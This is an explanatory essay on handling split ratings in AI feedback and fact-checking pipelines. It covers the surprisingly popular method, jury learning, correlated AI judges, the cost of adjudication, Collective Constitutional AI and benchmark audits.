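On 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the surprisingly popular method made 21.3% fewer errors than a simple majority vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge. In the art study, a typical professional had a 30% chance of recognising that a $100,000 work was worth more than $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. People know that most art is cheap, and a vote counts this shared knowledge once for every voter. The surprisingly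 popular method corrected for this by requiring only about 25% of votes to choose a high price.

Later tests on future events have been less impressive. *Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method to Predict NFL Games* originally reported that the method outperformed every alternative in the 2017 American football season. Lee, Danileiko and Vi later published a correction for a coding error, which reduced the number of games predicted correctly from 174 to 170 out of 256. With the corrected figures, the method no longer beat a simple majority.

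*Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (Rutchick, Ross and colleagues, 2020) reports three preregistered studies. In the table, experts are people who did well on a knowledge test.

| Events predicted | People | Majority correct | Surprisingly popular correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 216 football games | All | 53.9% | 51.4% |
| 216 football games | Experts | 59.0% | 60.2% |
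| 110 races in the 2018 US midterms | All | 79.1% | 80.0% |
| 110 races in the 2018 US midterms | Experts | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| 465 basketball games | Mostly knowledgeable fans | 65.9% | 67.3% |

The gains among knowledgeable people were between one and three percentage points, small enough to be due to chance. Among people who merely described themselves as extremely knowledgeable about politics, the method did worse than a majority vote on the midterms (71.8% against 77.3%). These tests were difficult because nobody knows the result of a future game the way some people know the capital of Pennsylvania, so the results are better evidence about forecasting than about fact-checking.

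### When partisans know each other's views

Nobody appears to have tested the method on a disputed fact where each political camp already knows how the other will vote. The theory suggests that it would lose most of its power. Suppose the camps are equal in size, and 90% of one and 20% of the other accept a correction, so 55% accept it overall. If the camps would vote this way whether or not the correction was true, and everyone knows this, the average forecast will also be 55%. Comparing the forecast with the vote would then provide no information about the truth.

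The method could still work if the evidence persuades more people than expected. If people forecast that 10% of the reluctant camp will accept the correction and 20% do, support for the correction is surprisingly high even though most of that camp rejects it. Asking for a separate forecast for each camp would make this gap between forecast and actual support easier to see. However, the same gap would appear, regardless of the evidence, if people merely exaggerated how partisan their opponents are. Researchers could test for this with true and false corrections that they had checked against records.

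Partisans could also manipulate the forecasts. In the Philadelphia example, if everyone who voted yes dishonestly forecast that 40% would vote yes, the average forecast would fall to about 50%. The actual 60% would then exceed the forecast, and the wrong answer would win. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) notes that the basic method assumes people don't vote strategically. Prelec and colleagues suggest rewarding people for accurate forecasts and for giving answers that turn out to be more common than forecast. Such payments may do little to deter someone who cares more about winning a political argument than about money.

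### Choosing whose judgments count

Some disagreements involve values as well as facts, and estimates of reliability cannot settle who should decide them. Jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, makes that choice explicit. A model learns to predict how each rater would judge a new item. The developer then specifies the make-up of a jury, such as how many members come from each demographic group, and the system combines the predicted judgments of raters who fit it.

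Suppose 75% of a targeted group and 30% of everyone else would call a comment hateful. If the group makes up a tenth of the raters, about 35% of all raters will call it hateful, and a majority vote will leave it up. If the group fills half the seats on the jury, the expected share rises to about 53%, and a majority would usually take the comment down. The result changes because the developer has openly decided to give the targeted group more say, not because anyone's opinion has changed.

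Later results are mixed. Muhumuza and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Eve Fleisig's team that predicting the targeted group's ratings recovers information that a majority vote discards. In their own study of hate speech, they trained a model with a separate output for each of 106 people who had labelled enough posts. It matched the majority label on 54.5% of disputed posts, compared with 57.9% for an ordinary model trained on majority labels, but it was less confident when it was wrong about whether a post was hateful or merely offensive (0.50 against 0.71).

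This was not a test of jury learning, because the researchers averaged all 106 predictions equally, which largely restores the majority's view. Their data also lacked the demographic details needed to choose a jury. They treated the majority label as correct, so a model would have lost points for accurately predicting the minority's view.

The proposal to train AI note writers on the predicted reactions of different Community Notes raters also models individual judgments, but it uses X's bridging algorithm to combine them instead of a jury someone has chosen. Both approaches depend on good predictions for people who have rated few items, and a poor model may replace an individual's opinion with a stereotype of their group.

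For a factual question, jury learning shifts the problem from deciding which answer is correct to deciding which jurors to trust. A developer could fill the jury with doctors to judge a medical answer, but must already have reason to think that the doctors are right. Even then, the system predicts what those doctors would say without asking them to look at the evidence.

### Checking the evidence

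Adjudication can show that a lone dissenter is right, because the adjudicator doesn't need to know how many people agreed. It works best when the adjudicator has evidence that the voters lacked. The English readers who dismissed 93 correct AI flags had little extra evidence, since they were looking largely at the same mammograms as everyone else. Experts can also disagree. In the MultiPref dataset, the two experts comparing the same AI answers disagreed about half the time.

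When a claim must cite a source that others can check, they have less need to trust the person who cites it. This brings the group closer to the conditions in which one correct member can persuade everyone else. X's Collaborative Notes use a version of this check. De and colleagues report that the AI system examines sources and images while drafting, rejects drafts with low estimated accuracy, and stops after ten failed attempts.

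Checking that a source supports a sentence does not ensure that the argument is sound. The "1 in trillions" note about the Los Angeles count used a genuine screenshot and reasonable arithmetic, but someone had to find the second update to see the mistake.

### Why more AI judges add little

AI judges can check evidence far more cheaply than people can, so developers often ask several models and accept the majority's answer. The benefit depends on whether the models make different mistakes. If *n* judges have an average correlation of *r* between their errors, their votes contain about as much information as

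*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent votes. With a correlation of zero, nine judges are worth nine votes. With a correlation of one, they are worth a single vote.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven developers that judged whether one sentence followed from another. *SynthAVE* (2026) did the same for 21 combinations of models and prompts that labelled products for online shops. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) studied judges that chose the better of two AI answers, as in reward model training.

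| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, five smaller models with two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

At a correlation of 0.39, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. Kohli's nine judges were right 72.0% of the time, and the best one alone was right 71.8% of the time. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual abilities would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong about 9% of the time.

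Kohli treated the majority answer of 100 human annotators as correct. Some of the AI judges' shared errors may therefore be cases where the judges were right and most of the annotators were wrong. The study is strong evidence that the models make similar judgments, but weaker evidence of how often they are all wrong.

Using better models does not solve the problem. The three advanced models in Hossain and colleagues' study were each right 91–93% of the time on one benchmark, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Models from different developers were about as closely correlated as models from the same developer. The correlation between advanced and smaller models was much lower, at 0.07. By the formula, one advanced model and one smaller model together count as about 1.9 votes, more than all three advanced models combined.

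However, a more independent panel is not always more accurate. On the same benchmark, a panel that mixed advanced and smaller models was equivalent to 3.8 independent votes but chose the right answer 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three advanced models. On a second benchmark, where the advanced models were less accurate, the mixed panel did better (71.3% against 68.0%).

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer among 15 models was correct on 84.3% of multiple-choice questions, while the best single model got 90.5% right. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so there was a correct minority for about nine in ten of the majority's errors, although with 15 models some of those correct answers were probably lucky guesses. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

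By contrast, *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that agreement among different models was a very good way to choose from 12 candidate solutions to reasoning problems, outperforming a single AI judge and specially trained checkers. The researchers attribute this to the models making different errors. A difficult calculation can go wrong in many ways, so two models that reach the same result are probably both right, whereas a tempting option on a law exam can lead all the models to the same wrong answer.

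More sophisticated ways of combining votes have helped in some studies but not others. Dawid and Skene's method and weighting votes by accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap between Kohli's panels and independent judges, even when Kohli used the correct answers to set the weights. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) introduced methods that use the statistical relationships among models' answers. These beat a simple majority, Dawid and Skene's method and the surprisingly popular method for every group of models tested.

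Hossain and colleagues recommend first testing the judges on a small set of questions with trusted answers. This can reveal a mistake that all the judges share, which votes alone cannot. For each of eight factual datasets, they used 100 such questions to choose among four voting rules. The procedure chose a simple majority every time, so the trusted answers helped measure the judges' reliability but did not lead to a better way of counting their votes.

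## What an AI feedback pipeline can do with split ratings

A developer whose raters split 7–3 over an AI answer can follow the majority, drop the item, keep the full distribution of ratings, train a separate score for each group of raters, or pay someone to check the evidence. The best choice depends on why the raters disagree, so it makes sense to sort the items by cause before choosing.

### Sorting the disagreements

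Carelessness is the cheapest cause of split ratings to test for. If the same people compare the same answers a few days later without seeing their earlier choices, some splits will disappear. *Skywork-Reward-V2* puts the cost of annotating one preference pair at $0.10 to $0.70, so repeating a comparison costs little.

Facts and values are easier to separate if raters answer a different question about each. Coyne points out that asking raters whether an output is true, given what they know, invites them to draw on evidence, while asking whether most people would find it offensive invites them to estimate public opinion. For example, an answer about immigration might give the wrong number of arrivals and sound hostile. The developer can check the number against official statistics and ask raters only about the tone.

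Some factual questions have no clear answer. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) describes a way to find them in datasets that test AI fact-checkers. Two annotators judged whether the AI's reasoning about each suspect item was correct and whether anything about the item was debatable. They agreed on only 52.4% of the items, so the researchers ran another round to rule out annotators' mistakes. The researchers then corrected the wrong labels, attributed 68 cases to errors by the AI, and moved 159 ambiguous items to a separate dataset.

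Other disagreements are trivial. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), a study of AI answers about blood cancer patients' records, has one category for annotators who gave the same answer in different words and another for annotators who were both right but gave different amounts of detail.

| Cause of the split | First step | If the split remains |
|---|---|---|
| Careless ratings | Ask the same people again | Drop the item |
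| Several acceptable answers | Ask whether each answer is acceptable | Keep all the acceptable ones |
| A checkable fact | Check the evidence if an error would be costly | Drop the item or mark it as unresolved |
| Values, with one rule for everyone | Look for agreement across groups | Leave the question open or hold a representative vote |
| Values, where answers can vary | Keep the distribution or score each group separately | Let users choose |

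Whoever sorts the items can influence the result, because calling a factual dispute a matter of values protects the side with weaker evidence. One safeguard is to treat an item as factual whenever someone can name a record that would settle it. Developers already use most of these steps, but nobody appears to have tested the whole sequence in a training pipeline.

### Following the majority or dropping the item

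Following the majority is easy, and it works well on factual questions if raters are usually right and make different mistakes. On questions of value, the argument for it is fairness. Coyne notes that people have more reason to accept majority rule when they vote on many issues, because those who lose one vote may win another. That reason is weak for a small group that loses nearly every time.

Dropping an item with split ratings avoids training a model on a label that may be wrong. The lost data may also matter less than it seems, since *Skywork-Reward-V2* found that adding 12 million uncurated preference pairs to a small starting set brought almost no improvement. But it can discard a correct answer along with the mistaken one.

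*UrduMMLU* (2026), a test of AI models in Urdu, shows how much a strict rule can remove. Two annotators answered each of 17,565 exam questions that had no answer key. The researchers kept a question only if both annotators chose the same answer and neither flagged it or was unsure. This removed 3,106 questions, including 1,611 on which the annotators chose different answers. In each of those 1,611 cases, one of the two may have been right.

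*SATA-BENCH* (2025), another test of AI models, instead had a third annotator settle disagreements. This person saw the original answer, four AI answers and the first two annotators' decisions, and could choose a final answer or discard the question. The project discarded only 47 of 1,650 questions for ambiguity or disagreement. Having reference answers to start from made the job easier, and seeing everyone else's answers may have led the third annotator to follow them.

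Whether to drop an item also depends on its use. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) argues that pairs of nearly equal answers may be usable for training, where errors average out over many examples, but make poor test questions, because a test treats each label as the truth. Errors don't average out if most raters share a bias, such as a preference for confident answers.

### Keeping the disagreement in the data

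If a disagreement is about values, keeping every rating preserves information that a single label would lose. In the toxicity experiment described earlier, models trained on all the ratings became less toxic than models trained on majority ratings.

Chua and colleagues' Malaysian data show that picking a single winner can be misleading. When the researchers kept only the most popular of three answers to each question, the first answer won 57 times and the third won 14 times. Yet answers in those two positions were almost equally acceptable, with majority support on 79 and 73 questions respectively. With three raters per question, ties were common, and the way the researchers broke them may explain much of the gap. They did not train a model, so they did not test whether keeping all the acceptable answers would improve one.

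Keeping the distribution of ratings is less useful for factual questions. If 30% of raters think a drug dose is safe, that does not make it 30% safe. Strong training can erase a 7–3 split, as shown earlier, so a developer who keeps the distribution must also use it, for example by having the model present several views.

A separate score for each group shows whether support for an answer is broad or one-sided, but the developer still has to decide how to combine the scores. Coyne describes a training method by Shyam Ramesh and colleagues (2024) that prioritizes the groups the model serves worst. This rule is attractive for questions of values, but on a factual question it could train the model toward one group's mistake.

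Group scores are also useful only if the answers include some that the groups would rate differently. Zhang and colleagues tried four ways of steering models toward particular values. All four worked poorly when the training answers came from ordinary sampling, even from 21 different models. They worked much better when one model wrote four answers at once, with instructions to reflect diverse values. Collecting more ratings of similar answers would not have fixed the poor results.

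### When checking the evidence pays

Many projects already use some form of adjudication. For *OSReward* (2026), a test of reward models for AI agents that operate computers, three annotators judged each recording of an agent's work and wrote down their reasons. Experienced researchers then reviewed the disagreements. The annotation, this review and a further check of difficult cases took about 800 hours in total.

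The rule for sending items to adjudication matters as much as the adjudicator. In one stage of *SafeTutors* (2026), a test of AI tutors, a senior researcher decided only the 152 of 3,600 cases in which three workers gave three different labels. When the workers split 2–1, the majority label stood without review, even if the dissenter was right. *VisJudge-Bench* (2025), which covers the quality of charts, queued all 3,090 of its tasks for experts, starting with those whose scores differed most. That order is reasonable if all errors are equally harmful, but a medical answer with mild disagreement may deserve attention before a chart with strong disagreement.

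Suppose the minority is right on 15% of split items, each error costs $200, and a check costs $20 and always finds the right answer. Checking 100 items costs $2,000 and prevents 15 errors that would have cost $3,000, so it pays. If the minority is right on only 5% of split items, the same checks save $1,000 and lose money overall, and they break even when the minority is right on 10%.

Real adjudicators make mistakes, including overruling majorities that were right. For a dispute with two sides, the calculation becomes

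gain per check = (adjudicator's accuracy − majority's accuracy) × cost of an error − price of the check

If the minority is right 15% of the time, the majority is right 85% of the time. An adjudicator who is right 90% of the time improves on that by five percentage points, which is worth $10 per item, so the $20 check no longer pays for itself unless the adjudicator is right more than 95% of the time. An adjudicator's expertise is therefore useful only to the extent that the adjudicator is more accurate than the majority on the disputed items.

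A wrong label on one training pair among hundreds of thousands is unlikely to cause $200 of damage, so most split pairs are not worth a $20 check. A check is easier to justify for a test question that will influence many decisions, or for a sample from a recurring type of dispute, where one finding can correct thousands of labels.

*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports a measured success rate for such checks. The researchers flagged a cybersecurity question when at least half of the AI models tested agreed on an answer other than the published one. An AI system with access to authoritative sources checked 998 of the 1,140 flagged questions and found the published answer wrong in 23.8% of them. At that rate and the prices in the example, each check would prevent about $48 of damage on average. The 23.8% rate comes from disagreements between models and an answer key, so the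 rate for split human ratings could be quite different.

The choice of adjudicator can also change the result. Jha found that replacing crowdworkers with experts changed the majority label on 23.6% of items in one dataset and 30.5% in another. The labels recorded preferences, so the experts' labels were not necessarily more accurate. A developer should test adjudicators on items with known answers before letting them settle split ratings.

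### A constitution that both groups accept

Cross-group agreement may be the right test when people disagree about values and everyone has to live with the same rule. No independent standard makes a blocked proposal correct in such a dispute, so blocking it does not suppress a truth. If a chatbot will serve two groups, each can fairly object to rules that only the other wants.

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, which organises public input into AI, tried this in 2023. They used the results to write a constitution, a list of principles that an AI system applies when comparing answers during training. The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* argues that people can understand and oversee written principles more easily than traditional training methods.

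For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults, roughly representative by age, gender, income and region, who had already read about or discussed generative AI. Participants proposed 1,127 rules and voted on one another's proposals. After the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and offensive or irrelevant statements, 275 remained.

Software sorted the participants by their votes into two opinion groups, one nearly twice the size of the other. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the share of each group that agreed with it:

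group-aware consensus = share agreeing in group A × share agreeing in group B

A statement with 86% support in each group scores 0.74. One with 98% support in the larger group and 60% in the smaller has almost the same overall support, about 85%, but scores only 0.59. The cut-off was effectively 0.723, so only the first would pass. No statement could pass with less than 72.3% support in either group.

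The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing constitution, so that they could compare the two lists. This put the threshold at 0.723, which they did not choose for its fairness. A longer or shorter list would have implied a different threshold.

The rule excluded both a statement that AI should put the common good above individual rights and one that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither side imposed its priority on the other, but the finished constitution contained no instruction for choosing between them. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left conflicts between principles to the model. The model's other training therefore determined the outcome by default, and that training is not neutral either.

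Agreement on general rules may also help with disputed facts. The public constitution included principles about sticking to facts and not endorsing misinformation. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model trained on the public constitution explained that the landings were real, while a model trained on Anthropic's existing constitution declined to give a view. People may agree that a chatbot should follow the evidence even if they would vote against what the evidence shows on a particular question. But the researchers wrote their questions to bring out differences between the models, so this example does not show how often the public constitution led to plainer answers.

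In broader tests, the two models were about equally good at language and mathematics, and the public model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. Its answers matched the opinions of every political group slightly less well, apparently because it declined to give an opinion more often. The researchers did not train a third model on the statements with the most overall votes, so the experiment does not show how much the cross-group rule contributed. Most statements were not very divisive, so many would probably have passed under either rule.

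*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The scoring method partly addresses this objection, because the larger group could not outvote the smaller one. But a minority spread across both groups was not protected. If 10% of each group strongly opposed a rule that everyone else supported, the rule would still score 0.81 and pass.

### Choosing what happens without agreement

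A pipeline can keep a high threshold and still handle split ratings more usefully than X does. On X, a post with a deadlocked correction looks the same as a post that nobody has questioned. Andreou and Sirivianos cite a 2020 study by Gordon Pennycook and colleagues, in which warnings on some false headlines made those without warnings seem more accurate. A platform that corrects only some posts may therefore lend credibility to the rest.

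X could instead show a deadlocked note with its evidence and a "disputed" label to indicate that raters disagree. Readers of the false claim about the Los Angeles vote count could then have followed a link to the county's results. But labeling alone would also have shown them the notes that defended the claim, so X would at least need to check that each note's source supports its conclusion. Some readers might also take "disputed" to mean that the facts were uncertain when they were not. Nobody appears to have published a trial of such labels on Community Notes.

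A pipeline can also match the threshold to the severity of the action. Wrongly removing a post does more damage than wrongly adding a warning, because readers can still see the post with the warning and judge it for themselves. X applies a demanding threshold to a mild action, since a note leaves the post in place.

The earlier example had 100 accurate contested corrections and 900 false partisan ones, and a correction appeared if at least six of ten people in each group approved it. The table compares that rule with one that requires only four of ten, and with a combination in which an adjudicator who is right 95% of the time decides on corrections that meet only the lower threshold.

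| Rule | Accurate corrections shown | False corrections shown | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six of ten in each group | 26 | 1 | 0 |
| Four of ten in each group | 73 | 44 | 0 |
| Six of ten, or four of ten plus a check | 71 | 3 | 91 |

The lower threshold nearly triples the number of accurate corrections but lets in many false ones. Adding the check keeps most of the gain and brings the pollution rate back to about 4%, the same as under the strict rule. At $20 each, the 91 checks would cost about $1,800, compared with $20,000 for checking every submission. The combination works because even partial support from the reluctant group helps separate accurate corrections from false ones. It would work less well if partisans learned to trade approvals to reach the lower threshold.

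Community Notes could also accept notes that raters agree on across either the political divide or the divide over institutional trust, with a check on notes that have agreement across only one. Andreou and Sirivianos leave open which rule X should adopt, and their evidence comes from reanalysing past ratings, not from a trial.

### Letting one flag count

Some benchmark projects exclude an item if a single reviewer objects to it, rather than requiring several to agree. In 2024, OpenAI hired 93 software developers to review SWE-bench, a test of whether AI models can fix real software problems. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that three developers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI excluded a task if any of them reported a serious flaw. This removed 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI accepted that the rule would discard some sound tasks so that it could be more confident in the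 rest.

That was a sensible trade because OpenAI needed only 500 tasks. If each reviewer wrongly flagged 10% of sound tasks, three reviewers working independently would exclude 27% of them. Losing sound tasks does little harm when plenty remain, but if a feedback pipeline discards an accurate correction, it may have no other to replace it.

Even this strict rule missed many flaws. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because one of the company's models often failed them. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and whenever one flagged a problem, another team checked it. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. So at least 16% of the full set was flawed, although three developers had passed each task.

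When ratings are split, it is better to use a flag to start a check than to exclude an item, because a single rater's objection then gets examined without deciding the outcome. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a similar process for SWE-Bench Pro, a newer test that the company had recommended as a replacement. An automated filter flagged 286 of its 731 tasks. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken, while engineers who reviewed them separately judged 249 to be broken. Five engineers examined each task and formed their own view before seeing the automated analysis, which made them less likely to copy its mistakes.

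Between 70% and 87% of those flags were therefore correct, depending on which review one trusts. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the test. Both audits show that checking flags can find errors that earlier reviewers missed. But they concern software tests, where an engineer can run the code, so they provide much less evidence about how well the approach would work for political claims.

### Auditing what the threshold blocks

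A developer can test a random sample of blocked judgments to find out whether checks are worth paying for. Suppose a pipeline has blocked 10,000 judgments, and reviewers check 200 of them without seeing the votes. If 30 are accurate, then an estimated 15% of the blocked judgments, or 1,500, are accurate, with a 95% interval of 10.7% to 20.6%, or roughly 1,070 to 2,060 judgments.

The suppression rate also depends on how many accurate judgments passed. If 4,500 passed, the threshold suppressed about 25% of all accurate judgments, with a range of roughly 19% to 31%. Checking 800 judgments instead of 200 would narrow the estimate of blocked accurate judgments to between about 1,270 and 1,760, but at $20 per judgment, the audit would cost $16,000 instead of $4,000.

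The smaller audit is enough to guide a decision. Even the low end of its interval is just above the 10% break-even point, so if each error costs $200 and the checks are reliable, reviewing all 10,000 blocked judgments should pay for itself. The review would cost $200,000 and prevent about $300,000 of damage.

Sorting the judgments by subject first would increase the net gain. Suppose half of them concern medicine, where 25% are accurate, and half concern history, where 5% are. Checking only the medical ones would cost $100,000 and prevent $250,000 of damage, raising the net gain from $100,000 to $150,000. An audit should therefore sample each type of item separately.

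The interval accounts for sampling error but not for reviewers' mistakes. If reviewers misjudged 5% of items in each direction, finding 30 accurate judgments in 200 would imply a true share of about 11%, not 15%. Most blocked judgments are inaccurate, so even a small tendency to approve bad ones inflates the estimate. Having two people independently review part of the sample would give some idea of how often reviewers make mistakes.

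### Trust and abuse

Accurate adjudication can still fail to persuade people, because it relies on a single referee, which Community Notes was meant to avoid. Distrust of the adjudicator could also spread to notes that both camps had approved. A platform could limit the damage by labelling adjudicated notes separately and linking to the evidence.

The pipeline could also send items with split ratings to a panel drawn from both camps. Andreou and Sirivianos cite a 2021 study by Jennifer Allen and colleagues, which found that a small, politically balanced group can judge disputed political news as well as professional fact-checkers. Such a panel might keep more of the public's trust than a single expert, but it could also deadlock, and someone would have to decide whether to publish the evidence without a verdict.

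Any system that lets raters in the minority submit flags also attracts people who want to misuse it. Suppose raters submit 1,000 flags and 15% are right. If an organised campaign adds 1,000 baseless ones, the share falls to 7.5%, below the break-even point for checking them. The campaign could exhaust the budget or delay honest flags until they no longer mattered, even if it lost every dispute.

A pipeline can require each flag to cite a source and limit how many flags one person can submit. It can also give priority to people whose earlier flags proved correct when checked. Their track record should depend on the results of those checks, not on whether they agreed with the eventual majority.
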